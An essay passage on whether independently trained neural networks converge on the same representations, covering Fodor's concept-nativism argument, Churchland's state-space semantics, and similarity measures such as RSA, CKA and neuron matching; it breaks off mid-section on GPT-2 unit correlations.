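# Convergent representations in independently trained neural networks, and what fixes the concepts they learn

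## The argument from convergence against innate concepts

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples by adjusting many internal numbers. Those numbers usually start out random, so two networks that learn the same task start out different, and the procedure doesn't guarantee that they will end up alike. In the mid-2010s, researchers began to compare the inner workings of such networks. They found that different networks often respond to the same items in similar, though far from identical, ways, as Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* recounts.

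Philosophers have argued since Plato over whether the mind has innate concepts or gets them from experience, and the finding that independently trained neural networks develop similar representations looks like evidence on that question. If learners that start from unrelated random numbers arrive at the same concepts, then perhaps the world determines, through the data, which concepts a learner ends up with, and nothing innate has to. This inference from an engineering result to a claim about minds is the argument from convergence.

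### One classifier, trained twice

Suppose a programmer wants to sort small photographs into ten kinds: cats, dogs, lorries and so on. Each photograph reaches the network as a list of numbers that record the brightness of its pixels. The network sends that list through a stack of layers. A layer is a row of simple units, which engineers also call artificial neurons, and each unit does the same small sum. It multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, and passes a single number on. For a unit that receives the numbers x₁ to xₙ,

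output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the w's are the weights, b is one more adjustable number, and f is a simple fixed function, for instance one that turns negative sums into zero. The final layer has ten units, one for each kind, and the unit with the largest output gives the network's answer.

The programmer decides how many layers the network has, how many units are in each, how they connect and what f is. These decisions make up the architecture. A random number generator supplies the weights' starting values, called the network's initialization. The generator produces the same weights whenever it is given the same seed, which is a single number, and different weights if the seed is changed. With these starting weights, the network's answers are no better than guesses.

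Training improves on the guesses. The programmer supplies photographs with their correct labels, and also an objective, a formula whose value L is large when the network's answer is far from the label and small when it is close. For each weight the training program works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower L, and then nudges the weight in the direction that lowers it:

new w = old w − η · ∂L/∂w

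Here ∂L/∂w is the rate at which L changes as the weight changes, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The program repeats this many times over the whole collection of photographs. Nobody enters a description of whiskers or wheels. If a unit learns to respond to whiskers, it is because doing so helped reduce L.

When the trained network processes a photograph of a cat, every unit in a layer outputs a number. The list of these numbers, a vector, is the network's representation of the photograph at that layer. A feature is a property, such as the presence of whiskers, that a single unit or a pattern of activity across many units can respond to.

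Then the programmer changes the seed and trains a second network with the same photographs, architecture and objective. The weights of the two networks, A and B, differ both before and after training. The seventh unit in A may respond to whiskers and the seventh in B to wheels, because the order of units within a layer is arbitrary. But the networks can agree in how their representations relate to one another. For example, both may give cats and dogs similar vectors and lorries a very different one. Ilia Sucholutsky, an AI researcher at New York University, described this kind of comparison to Quanta Magazine as measuring "the similarity of similarities".

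If A and B do agree in this way, the explanation could be the data, the endowment, or some mixture of the two. The endowment is everything a learner has before it receives any data: its architecture, learning rule, objective and starting weights. The argument from convergence is that the data explains the agreement.

### Concepts, nativists and empiricists

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) calls concepts the building blocks of thoughts. Someone who believes that dogs bark has a concept of dogs and a concept of barking. Philosophers conventionally write the names of concepts in capitals, so DOG is the concept and dogs are the animals. They disagree about what a concept is. Some hold that it is an ability, such as the ability to tell cats from other things and draw inferences about them, and others that it is an abstract meaning. The default view in cognitive science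 is that a concept is a mental representation, a symbol in the head that stands for something. This is a stronger sense of "representation" than the engineer's sense used in the last few paragraphs, in which a vector of unit outputs is a representation whether or not it stands for anything.

Many concepts, such as NOCTURNAL ANIMALS THAT LIVE IN TREES, have other concepts as parts. It is harder to tell whether lexical concepts, those expressed by single words, do too. The textbook example is BACHELOR, which on the traditional account consists of UNMARRIED and MAN. A primitive concept has no other concepts as parts, but as Rule and Piantadosi (2025) point out in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, it may still have structure of another kind, for example in the activity of neurons.

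Nativism about concepts is roughly the view that many concepts are innate, and empiricism is the view that people acquire them from experience. Cain, in *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*, gives roughly this definition and admits that it is blunt. If it is taken too literally, no one would count as an empiricist, because a mind with no inborn structure could not learn anything from experience. Buckner (2023), in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, quotes the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's observation that even the strictest behaviorists were "knowingly and cheerfully" up to their necks in innate mechanisms.

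The better question is what kind of inborn structure there is. Margolis and Laurence (2024), in *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate*, frame it in terms of an "acquisition base", all the unlearned psychological structures from which concept acquisition ultimately starts. An empiricist's acquisition base contains sensory and motor representations and domain-general learning mechanisms, which serve any subject matter. A nativist accepts all of those and adds abstract representations and domain-specific mechanisms, each built for one subject such as number or other people's minds. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, for instance, credits infants with six such systems, for objects, places, numbers, forms, agents and social beings. On this definition, a nativist can believe in a great deal of learning but denies that it starts from a domain-general base alone.

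One standard argument for nativism appeals to uniformity. As Laurence and Margolis (2002) summarize Noam Chomsky's case about language in *Radical Concept Nativism*, children in widely varying and often impoverished surroundings develop the same capacities quickly and in much the same way, and a rich shared endowment would explain this. Convergence among neural networks challenges this reasoning, because the networks are said to reach similar outcomes from random starting weights.

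### Fodor's argument

The most extreme nativist position rests on a different argument, about what learning is. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor presented it in *The Language of Thought* in 1975 and kept revising it for over thirty years.

Fodor's argument for innate concepts, as Laurence and Margolis set it out, starts from a kind of laboratory experiment. A psychologist makes up a word, "flurg", and shows a volunteer a series of cards. The volunteer guesses whether each card is flurg and is told whether the guess was right. Unknown to the volunteer, "flurg" means green. A volunteer might first suppose that the flurg cards are the ones with circles, drop that idea after seeing a red circle that is not flurg, and try others before settling on green. Psychologists described this as learning a concept. Fodor objects that the volunteer had to think "flurg things are the green ones" to test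 that idea, and had to notice which cards were green to collect evidence for it. Both require the concept GREEN. So the volunteer already had the concept and used it to learn what the word means, or which cards get a "yes".

Fodor thought the point was general. He held that learning a concept, unlike acquiring one through a blow to the head, has to be a rational process in which evidence supports what the learner ends up with, and that the only such process anyone had described was forming and testing hypotheses. A learner can build a hypothesis about a complex concept from the concept's parts, but a primitive concept has no parts, so the only hypothesis that would work already contains the concept. He concluded that nobody can learn a primitive concept. At a 2005 symposium transcribed in *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (Niyogi and Snedeker, 2005), Fodor said that this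 was nothing new and that empiricists since Locke had taken it for granted, while assuming that the primitives were few and sensory.

The conclusion was radical because Fodor also argued, in 1981, that almost no lexical concept has parts. He tried to define the verb "paint". Covering something with paint is not enough, because an exploding paint factory covers bystanders with paint but does not paint them. Requiring an agent does not help, since someone who kicks a bucket of paint over his own shoes has not painted them. Requiring an intention also fails, since Michelangelo intentionally covered the Sistine ceiling with paint, but he was painting a picture on it, not painting the ceiling. Fodor reasoned that if even this verb cannot be defined, most words cannot be, and most lexical concepts are primitive. Laurence and Margolis cite an estimate that an ordinary adult knows at least 60,000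 words, so at least that many concepts would be unlearned, including CARBURETOR. This view is called radical concept nativism, and almost nobody besides Fodor has accepted it.

By 2005 Fodor had decided that his argument did not need the claim about definitions. He now held that anyone who can think about a property already has the concept of it. To learn BACHELOR, a person would have to confirm that it is the concept of an unmarried man, which requires thinking about unmarried men and therefore already having the concept. On this version of the argument, no concept can be learned, not even a complex one. Fodor immediately added that an unlearned concept need not be innate, because experience might trigger it without serving as evidence for it.

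Rule and Piantadosi explain why Fodor's reasoning extends to neural networks, even though training a network does not look much like testing hypotheses. The program in the worked case adjusted weights by a rule, without forming a hypothesis that any photograph showed a cat. But an architecture defines a space of possible weight settings, and each setting amounts to one hypothesis about how to get from inputs to answers. Training moves the network around in that space and adds nothing to it, so everything A and B became was possible from the moment the programmer fixed the architecture. Laurence and Margolis likewise show that one can restate the 1981 argument without mentioning hypotheses: a concept is either constructed from primitives or innate, lexical concepts are not constructed, and so they are innate.

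### Two things "fix" can mean

The argument from convergence concludes that the world fixes which concepts a learner gets, but "fixes" is ambiguous. It can mean that the world causes the learner to acquire DOG rather than some other concept or none. It can also mean that the world determines what makes something the concept it is, such as what makes a symbol or pattern of activity about dogs.

What causes someone to acquire a concept can differ from what makes the concept about a particular thing. Suppose a blow to the head left someone with the concept DOG. The blow would have caused the person to acquire the concept, but it would have nothing to do with why the concept is about dogs.

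Fodor's own theory of content, which Laurence and Margolis use as their example, is a more serious case of the same separation. On that theory, DOG is about dogs because of a lawful connection between dogs and occurrences of DOG in the mind. Other things can trigger DOG by mistake, such as a large cat that a driver sees cross the road on a dark night. But cats would not trigger DOG if dogs did not, whereas dogs would trigger it even if cats never did, and this one-way dependence makes DOG a concept of dogs alone. So actual dogs in the world fix what DOG is about. Fodor also held that nobody learns DOG, which is consistent with this theory because what a concept means is a separate question from how people acquire it.

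The classifier raises both questions as well. Suppose every training photograph of a cat shows it sitting on a carpet, and a unit in network A comes to respond strongly to these pictures. The photographs caused the unit to respond as it does. A theory of content is still needed to settle whether its activity represents cats, carpets or cats on carpets.

Nativism and empiricism, as defined above, are views about how concepts are acquired, so the convergence argument counts against nativism only if it shows that the world fixes concepts in the causal sense.

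### The argument from convergence

With those terms in place the argument runs as follows.

1. Networks with different starting points and designs come to have the same representations.
2. What differs between these networks cannot explain what they have in common.
3. What they have in common is the data and, behind the data, the world.
4. To have the same representations is to have the same concepts.

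Therefore the world and the data, and not an endowment, fix which concepts are learned.

The argument from convergence differs from a more familiar empiricist argument, which rests on what neural networks can do. Buckner holds that the achievements of deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, make it substantially more plausible that rational cognition can do without innate theories or concepts. The argument from convergence is more ambitious. It aims to use the agreement between networks, if it holds up, to explain why learners acquire these concepts rather than another set that would have served as well.

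Testing Premise 1 requires a standard for comparing representations, because A and B never have the same weights. The choice of standard may determine how much agreement there is. We can then measure how closely networks agree when only the seed differs and when the architecture differs too, and whether a network trained only on images agrees with one trained only on text. The Platonic representation hypothesis, the 2024 claim that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, concerns this last question.

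Premise 2 uses a type of reasoning that John Stuart Mill described in the nineteenth century as the method of agreement: if several cases share an effect and only one other circumstance, that circumstance is the likely cause. If A and B started from different random weights, neither set of weights can be the reason for a trait they share. That leaves the data as the explanation only if data alone can determine the trait, which is partly a mathematical question. A body of data might be compatible with exactly one representation, or with many that fit it equally well.

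Premise 3 makes two claims that need separate tests. The first is that the networks share nothing but the data. A and B also had the same architecture, learning rule and objective, and even networks of different designs may have some of these in common. The second claim is that what the networks learn from the data reflects the world. Quanta Magazine ranks the possible evidence for this. Networks trained on one dataset may agree only because they picked up the same quirks of that dataset. Agreement across different datasets would be better evidence that their representations reflect the world, and agreement across different kinds of data, pictures and text, would be better still. Phillip Isola, senior author of the paper that proposed the Platonic hypothesis, told the magazine that image and text models agree because they are "both shadows of the same world". But they may instead share a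 human record of the world, since people took the photographs, chose which ones to keep, and wrote the captions.

Premise 4 moves the argument from engineering to philosophy. It equates agreement between vectors with possession of the same concepts, so it depends on what makes something a concept and what makes it the concept it is. Whether the conclusion follows from the premises also depends on which nativist is the target. Fodor thought that nearly every word expresses an unlearned concept, while Spelke posits six inborn systems and a great deal of learning. If all four premises are true, they would threaten different claims in each view.

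## What it means for two networks to have the same representation

Networks A and B, the two classifiers that differ only in their seed, almost never produce the same numbers for the same photograph. If they have the same representation, it must be in a sense that doesn't require the numbers to match. Philosophers argued in the 1990s over whether any such sense exists, and most measures used today rest on one side's answer.

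### Churchland's map of meanings

A layer with three units gives each item three numbers, so every item is a point in a three-dimensional space with one axis per unit, called the layer's activation space. The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a concept is a position or region in such a space, and that two concepts are similar in meaning to the extent that they lie close together. One of his examples was a space for faces, with axes for properties such as the width of the nose.

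Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected in their 1992 book *Holism* that closeness relates points only within one space. To compare a point in one person's space with a point in another's, we have to know that the two spaces are the same, and for that their axes must mean the same thing. But sameness of meaning is what the proposal was meant to explain. The classifiers have the same problem, since a high seventh number may mean whiskers in A and wheels in B.

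Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, give the example of two people's concepts of Nebraska. One person thinks Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara. The other has never heard of Guadalajara, and so has no axis for distance from it. Churchland's spaces provide no rule for deciding how different this makes their concepts, because closeness is undefined between spaces with different axes.

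Fodor and Lepore also ask what makes an axis stand for nose width at all. Its position relative to other axes can't be the answer, because what those axes stand for would need explaining in the same way. Churchland eventually appealed to causal connections between the network and the world. Fodor and Lepore reply that if a causal connection can make an axis stand for redness, one could also make the concept DOG stand for dogs, and then a concept's position wouldn't be needed to explain what it stands for.

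### Laakso and Cottrell's experiment

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, accept that a representation's meaning depends on its relations to other representations, but deny that this puts different spaces beyond comparison. Their method runs the same m items through both networks and measures, in each, the straight-line distance between every pair of items:

d(i, j) = √[(xᵢ₁ − xⱼ₁)² + … + (xᵢₕ − xⱼₕ)²]

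Here xᵢ₁ is the first unit's output for item i, and h is the number of units. Each network yields a list of m(m − 1)/2 distances, and the score is the correlation between the two lists. The score is 1 if the lists have a perfect increasing linear relation and about 0 if they have no linear relation. The method doesn't compare one network's axes with the other's, so the networks can have different numbers of units.

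Laakso and Cottrell tried it on networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each network had a hidden layer of three units between its input and output. To imitate species with different sense organs, they encoded the samples in four ways. The first encoding gave the strength of the light at twelve wavelengths as twelve decimals, and the second gave the same readings as 96 zeros and ones. The third turned each reading into a bump of activity across five input units. The fourth was only the sample's serial number, which carried some information because the database listed the samples by colour. They trained five networks on each encoding, starting from different random weights.

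Networks with the same encoding agreed closely, with correlations above 0.87 between their hidden layers. Across the three encodings based on light readings, the correlations were above 0.8. In another experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. Networks with one or two units failed to learn the task, but those with three to ten had an average pairwise correlation of 0.934 on each of the two encodings tested. Distances between hidden-layer activations correlated with input distances at only 0.23 for the light readings and 0.33 for the serial numbers, so the hidden layers weren't just copying the input.

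The agreement between "species" is weaker evidence than it looks, because the decimal and bump encodings already correlated at nearly 1 before training, and each correlated with the binary encoding at about 0.6. The serial numbers are the harder test, because the distances between them were almost unrelated to those in the other encodings. Networks trained on them agreed less with the rest, and in the experiment with varied hidden layers the correlation fell to about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell attribute this mostly to shorter training. Still, these networks had learned to apply the same five colour labels, even though their geometries differed widely.

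Churchland took up the method in 1998 and called it "a decisive answer" to Fodor and Lepore.

### Neurons and meanings

Fodor and Lepore reply that Churchland's account answers a different question. They had asked how minds with different beliefs can share concepts, and Churchland explained how creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar brain states. They liken explaining this to explaining how a vacuum tube and a transistor can both be amplifiers, which is a fair question but has nothing in particular to do with meaning. An axis of an activation space corresponds to a neuron or unit, whereas an axis of a space of meanings corresponds to a property, such as being animate. The claim that similar brain states have similar contents therefore needs a further argument, and Fodor and Lepore find none in Churchland.

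They add a counterexample in which one person's concept ROCK has a position on three axes: hard to soft, black to white, and heavy to light. Another person's concept has the same position on those axes, but this person also has an axis for animacy and believes rocks are more animate than turtles. The smaller space fits inside the larger one, yet it seems wrong to call the two concepts similar.

This example counts against Churchland's own account of the method, which looks for matching shapes within a shared subspace. It counts less against the correlation of distances, because someone who thinks that rocks are livelier than turtles will place rocks nearer to animals than other people do, and the distances will show this as long as the test items include some animals. But the objection that similar activity need not have similar content doesn't depend on the example, so it still applies.

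Fodor and Lepore also doubt that similarity of meaning can replace sameness of meaning. "Nixon is dead" is true only if Nixon is dead. Being comatose on his deathbed is quite similar, but it isn't enough. Someone who wants a diamond may have no interest in a stone manufactured to resemble one. Similar things are similar in some respect, and it can matter a great deal which one. A correlation of 0.93 doesn't establish whether two representations are similar in the respect that matters. Premise 4 requires the concepts to be the same, and no score short of perfect agreement establishes that by itself.

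### Five standards of agreement

Neuroscientists had the same problem. In *Representational Similarity Analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) point out that testing a model against brain recordings requires defining which unit of the model corresponds to which recorded cell or patch of tissue. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids this matching as Laakso and Cottrell did, by correlating two tables of distances. The researcher chooses the kind of distance and correlation. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) note that the dispute over Churchland's proposal was important to the method's development.

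Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, uses similarities in place of distances. The similarity of items i and j is the product of their vectors, Kᵢⱼ = xᵢ · xⱼ, and the table of all these numbers is the network's kernel. The analyst adjusts the kernels K and L of the two networks so that every row and column averages zero, and then computes

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where each sum runs over all pairs of items. The result is 1 for kernels that match up to a change of scale, and 0 for kernels with nothing in common.

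A looser standard keeps only each item's nearest neighbours and discards the exact distances. Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024) take a related step in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, moving from the geometry of a representation to its topology. They note that a table of dissimilarities, which describes the geometry, already leaves out the roles of individual neurons.

Other standards use the vectors directly. An analyst can look for a linear map, a fixed table of weights that turns A's vector for each item into B's, and test it on items not used to choose the weights. In model stitching, an engineer joins the early layers of A to the later layers of B and trains only a thin connecting layer. If the hybrid performs about as well as B did, the layers count as interchangeable. The strictest standard matches individual units, so if A has a whisker unit, B must have one too.

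| Standard | What has to match | Changes to the vectors that make no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Shared neighbours | Each item's k closest items | Shifting, rotating, mirroring, uniform scaling, and any warping that keeps the same neighbours |
| Shared similarity table (RSA with straight-line distances, CKA) | The relative similarity of every pair | Shifting, rotating, mirroring and uniform scaling |
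| Linear map | Every vector, after translation | In the network the map starts from, all of these and also stretching or shearing |
| Interchangeable layers | The hybrid's performance | Anything the connecting layer can undo or B's later layers disregard |
| Matching units | Each unit's responses | Reordering the units |

The table runs roughly from weak to strict, and a perfect match of units guarantees agreement by every other standard. The standards in between don't follow a strict order. Two networks with identical distances always have a linear map between them, but the reverse is false, because a linear map can stretch one direction tenfold and so change most of the distances. A finding that two networks "share a representation" is therefore hard to assess without knowing which standard the researchers used.

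### A neighbour score by hand

Suppose two small networks each represent five animals with a single number. Network A gives cat 1, dog 2, wolf 4, salmon 9 and shark 11, which roughly separates mammals from fish. Network B gives salmon 1, cat 3, dog 4, wolf 8 and shark 9, which looks more like an ordering by danger. We list each animal's two nearest neighbours (k = 2) in each network and count how many neighbours the two lists share.

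| Animal | Nearest two in A | Nearest two in B | Shared | Share of k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | dog, wolf | dog, salmon | 1 | 0.5 |
| Dog | cat, wolf | cat, salmon | 1 | 0.5 |
| Wolf | dog, cat | shark, dog | 1 | 0.5 |
| Salmon | shark, wolf | cat, dog | 0 | 0 |
| Shark | salmon, wolf | wolf, dog | 1 | 0.5 |

The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average of the last column, 2.0 / 5 = 0.4.

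A score of 0.4 is worse than chance here. Each item has n − 1 possible neighbours, so if B's k neighbours were random, each of A's k neighbours would have a probability of k/(n − 1) of being among them. The expected score is therefore k/(n − 1), which is 2/4 = 0.5 for the five animals. With 1,024 items and k = 10, it is 10/1,023, or about 0.0098, so a score of 0.4 would be about forty times the chance level. Comparisons of large networks also need a correction for inflated scores.

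### Points that can trade places

Two networks with a perfect similarity score may still not have the same concepts. Suppose one network places four colours at the corners of a square, with red at (1, 0), yellow at (0, 1), green at (−1, 0) and blue at (0, −1). Adjacent corners are √2 apart and opposite corners are 2 apart. A second network swaps red and green, so that red things produce (−1, 0) and green things produce (1, 0). The distance between each pair of colours is the same in both networks, so the correlation between their tables of distances is 1.

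This is harmless in itself, since the networks use mirror-image codes and there is no reason why red should have one code rather than another. But it is a problem for anyone who thinks that the distances make a concept the concept it is. RED lies √2 from two colours and 2 from the remaining one, and so does GREEN, so the geometry doesn't distinguish them. Laakso and Cottrell can pair the points correctly only because they label each one with the stimulus that produced it. The measures in the table above also require someone to feed the same items to both networks or otherwise supply the pairing, so they depend on a connection between activity and item that must be in place before anyone calculates a distance.

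### Same geometry, different cues

Two networks can also have matching geometries when they rely on different properties of the input. Dujmović and colleagues give the example of one system that sorts objects by shininess and another that sorts them by shape. Glossy balloons and light bulbs are alike in both shine and shape, and dogs differ from them in both, so the two systems would produce similar tables of distances for these objects even though neither uses the other's cue.

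They then built such a case with real networks. They trained one image classifier on ordinary photographs in ten categories and another of the same design on photographs that each contained one altered pixel, whose location indicated the category. They chose the ten locations so that the distances between them followed the distances between categories in the ordinary network. The pixel-trained network classified the altered photographs perfectly but did little better than chance when the pixel was missing, so it had evidently learned almost nothing about dogs or ships. The ordinary network did equally well with or without the pixel.

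When both networks processed photographs containing the pixel, their RSA score came close to the highest possible, about what two ordinary networks score with each other. Placing the pixels at locations unrelated to the ordinary network's geometry, or in an arrangement that reversed it, gave a much lower score. In a similar test with small patches, the patch-reading network scored as high against recordings from the visual cortex of macaques as a network trained on natural photographs did.

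Natural images don't contain cues tuned by an experimenter, so the researchers dropped the tuned locations and followed only the ordinary hierarchy of categories. They placed the pixels for animate things near one another, and those for faces nearer to each other than to those for bodies. This was enough to match an ordinary network's score against human brain recordings. Categories in real image collections have this sort of hierarchy in shape, colour and texture at once, so the researchers think it plausible that unnoticed cues raise scores in published work. They don't claim to have found such a cue, and they criticise the inferences people draw from RSA, not the method itself.

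The pixel-trained and ordinary networks matched on one set of test images, but their scores were low on photographs without the pixel, so a wider set would have exposed the difference. The geometric criterion can therefore still work in principle, provided that two networks count as having the same geometry only when they match over a wide enough range of inputs. In practice, this helps only if researchers know which cues to separate, and many cues occur together in natural photographs.

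Stitching tests whether one network can use what another produces. In 2025, Smith, Mannering and Marcu reported in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* that it can succeed even between networks that represent very different information. They stitched image classifiers to others with very different biases, and to networks trained on other tasks and other kinds of data. Even clustered random noise could replace the early layers. This makes sense because, if A's vectors fall into ten well-separated clusters, the connecting layer can send each cluster to a region that B's later layers treat as one of ten categories, regardless of how the clusters arose. Successful stitching is therefore good evidence that the representations contain separable groups, but much weaker evidence that they share content.

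### Translation from the inside

The best case for the other side comes from work that doesn't use the experimenter's labels. Fodor argued in 1998 that similarity between concepts presupposes identity. If your concept of George Washington is similar to mine because we share beliefs about him, those beliefs must be either the same, which brings identity back in, or only similar, which makes the account circular. *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems* (Goldstone and Rogosky, 2002) responds with an algorithm that matches concepts across two systems using only the distances between concepts within each system.

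The algorithm keeps a number between 0 and 1 for every possible pairing of a concept in one system with a concept in the other, and starts them all near 0.5. It then raises or lowers each number repeatedly. The support for pairing concept q with concept x is

R(q, x) = Σ e^(−|D(q, r) − D(x, y)|) · C(r, y) / (min(m, n) − 1)

where D is the distance between two concepts in the same system, C(r, y) is the current strength of the pairing of r with y, m and n are the numbers of concepts in the two systems, and the sum runs over all the other concepts r and y. So a pairing gains strength if q stands to its neighbours as x stands to theirs, and neighbours that the algorithm has already paired with confidence count for more. Rival pairings that involve q or x reduce it.

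To test this, Goldstone and Rogosky scattered points at random on a plane, copied them with slight random displacements, and ran the algorithm 1,000 times for each setting. With a displacement of 0.3 per cent, the algorithm recovered every pairing in fewer than half the runs for systems of three concepts, 74 per cent for five and 92 per cent for fifteen. Larger systems are easier because each concept's pattern of distances becomes more distinctive. At 0.6 per cent, the success rate for fifteen concepts fell to 17 per cent, though random guessing would recover every pairing less than once in a trillion attempts.

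The algorithm can separate two concepts that have the same set of distances to the rest. In one five-point system, two points each lay 187, 278, 333 and 400 units from the others, and the algorithm still matched both correctly every time by using the distances among the remaining points. In the square of colours, swapping red and green leaves every distance in the table unchanged, so no method that uses only distances could do better than guess. But a large conceptual system is unlikely to be so symmetrical.

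This is impressive evidence for geometry, but the conditions were favourable. One system was a copy of the other, so a correct translation always existed, and the displacements were tiny. If the percentages refer to the range over which the points were scattered, displacements of 0.6 per cent would leave the two sets of distances correlated at above 0.99, far closer than the 0.93 that Laakso and Cottrell found between trained networks. Another algorithm might tolerate more noise. Goldstone and Rogosky found that distances worked best when combined with outside information, such as a shared label. Fixing a single correct pairing in advance improved many others.

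They also say that their method shows which concept in one system corresponds to which in the other, not what any concept means, and they think correspondence is what we need. Two concepts can correspond without being identical. John may believe that mushrooms grow from seeds and Joan that they grow from spores, yet his MUSHROOM corresponds to hers. But similarity isn't enough for correspondence. John's ALLIGATOR resembles Joan's CROCODILE but doesn't correspond to it, because his CROCODILE is a better match for hers.

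### How much of Premise 4 to grant

This suggests a weaker version of Premise 4 that is reasonable to accept. If two networks arrange a large and varied set of items in closely matching ways, and the researchers have separated the likely cues, then the networks probably draw the same distinctions among those items, and a state in one has a counterpart in the other. This doesn't show that these states are concepts of dogs, or concepts at all. On external theories of content, such as Fodor's own, whether they are concepts of dogs also depends on how they are connected to dogs.

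Much of the argument from convergence needs only the weaker premise, that many networks develop the same system of counterparts. The argument's conclusion is about causes, and a shared system would need a causal explanation whatever the counterparts mean. But the premise applies only to networks that match closely on varied items, by a standard strict enough to exclude mere clustering, so a modest score on one collection of photographs isn't enough.

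## Agreement across random starts and architectures

The simplest test of Premise 1 is to train the same network twice from different random seeds and compare the results. If networks disagree when only their starting weights differ, agreement between networks of different designs would be surprising. Researchers have run such tests on image and text networks for about a decade, and the agreement they report ranges from about 1 per cent to nearly 100. Much of that range comes from differences in what they counted.

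### The universality claim

*Convergent Learning* (Yixuan Li and colleagues, 2015) compared image classifiers with different starting weights. According to *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024), this line of work found that networks learn the same subspaces but not the same units. A group of units in one network may jointly carry the same information as a group in another, even though no single unit in the first group matches one in the second.

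In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues proposed that different networks trained on similar tasks form similar features and similar circuits, where a circuit is a group of features joined by weights. Researchers kept finding units that respond to edges, and units that respond to curves at a particular angle, in one image classifier after another. Olah and colleagues presented this universality claim as speculative. If it is true, researchers might one day compile a periodic table of circuits and consult it when they study a new network. In 2023, *Rosetta Neurons* by Amil Dravid and colleagues gave more examples of units that recur across vision models.

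Finding curve detectors in five networks is good evidence that curve detectors recur across networks. But a list of such successes doesn't show what proportion of the networks' other features recur, and Premise 1 depends on that proportion.

### Ten networks and the same photographs

Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, ran almost the same experiment as the one with networks A and B. They trained ten copies of a nine-layer classifier on small photographs in ten categories. Each copy received the same photographs in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. All ten reached similar accuracy on new photographs, between 84.4 and 85.9 per cent.

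The researchers then used RSA to compare the networks layer by layer on 1,000 test photographs. Their score was the squared correlation, which measures how much of the variation in one network's distances can be predicted from the other's. The networks agreed closely in the first layer, but the score fell with depth and reached 0.44 in the last. That is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.67, compared with 0.93 for Laakso and Cottrell's small colour networks. For a second design, the score fell to 0.71. For ten copies of AlexNet, a larger classifier trained on a much bigger collection, it fell to 0.62 in one late layer and recovered to 0.84 in the next-to-last.

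Mehrer and colleagues trained networks on non-overlapping sets of photographs of the same ten categories. This reduced agreement between the networks about as much as changing the seed did, which counts against the view that the data fixes a representation regardless of the starting weights.

However, the networks differed mostly in how they arranged the photographs within each category. When the researchers averaged the vectors of all the photographs in each category and compared only the distances between the ten averages, the score rose to 0.88. Averages of randomly chosen groups of photographs agreed less well, so averaging alone doesn't explain the rise. The training labels required the networks to separate the ten categories but didn't specify which should be close together, so the fact that the networks arranged them in much the same way is a real case of convergence. Where a particular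 cat lay among the other cats depended on the seed, and the labels didn't distinguish one cat from another.

Training also made the networks less alike. Agreement was high after one pass through the photographs, then declined as accuracy improved (correlation −0.91). This is the opposite of what we would expect if better learners converged on a single representation. The researchers limited the decline by using dropout, which switches off random units during training, and by averaging over several such switched-off versions in testing. Together, these raised the last-layer score from 0.44 to as much as 0.68.

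Networks of different designs seem to agree even less. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* compares vision networks by how strongly each favours one category over another on each image. Networks from the same family agreed much more than networks from different families. All the networks had trained on the same dataset, but they didn't appear to reach a single solution. Their agreement was not significantly higher than that between two monkeys. Earlier studies that compared networks' errors had found much more consistency between networks than between humans, so the conclusion again depends on the measure.

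### Measures that disagree about seeds

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, compared pairs of twelve-layer BERT language models that differed only in their random seed, and got opposite results from two similarity measures. PWCCA, a popular measure, finds weighted combinations of units in each network whose activity correlates as highly as possible. By this measure, the seventh layer of one model was further from the seventh layer of the other than from any other layer in its own network. By CKA, the two seventh layers were closer to each other than either was to the fourth or tenth layer of its own network.

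CKA gives a more favourable result partly because two networks can score highly on it while differing in information that matters for a task. Ding and colleagues took the last layer of a BERT model and deleted directions of activity, starting with those along which activity varied least. They had to delete 97 per cent of the directions before CKA showed as large a difference as it did between two seeds. By then, a simple classifier that used the remaining activity to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative was right only 63 per cent of the time, down from 80, where guessing would give 50. PWCCA detected the change after they had deleted about 55 per cent of the directions, when accuracy was still 75 per cent.

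Ding and colleagues first assumed that networks differing only in seed are similar, and they faulted PWCCA for rating them as dissimilar. A test of Premise 1 can't use that standard, because it assumes the answer. Their later, more useful standard rates a measure by how well the differences it finds between representations match differences in what can be done with them. An older measure, the Procrustes distance, did consistently well by this standard. It rotates one network's vectors to fit the other's as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap. On BERT it fell between the two extremes, since it separated a change of seed from a change of layer only when the layers were four or five apart. Ding and colleagues also point out that the seed sometimes greatly affects how networks handle unusual inputs, so some of the disagreement between seeds has practical consequences.

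### Counting neurons

Gurnee and colleagues applied the strictest standard from the previous section, matching units, to five copies of GPT-2. GPT-2 is an OpenAI language model that predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The copies had trained on the same text from different random seeds. This was the most favourable case for finding agreement, because changing the text or the design as well should only reduce agreement.

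They recorded each unit's activity over 100 million tokens. For unit i in the first model, they found the highest correlation ρ with any unit j in another model, subtracted a baseline, and averaged the result over the four other models:

excess(i) = average over models of [max ρ(i, j) − max ρ̄(i, j)]

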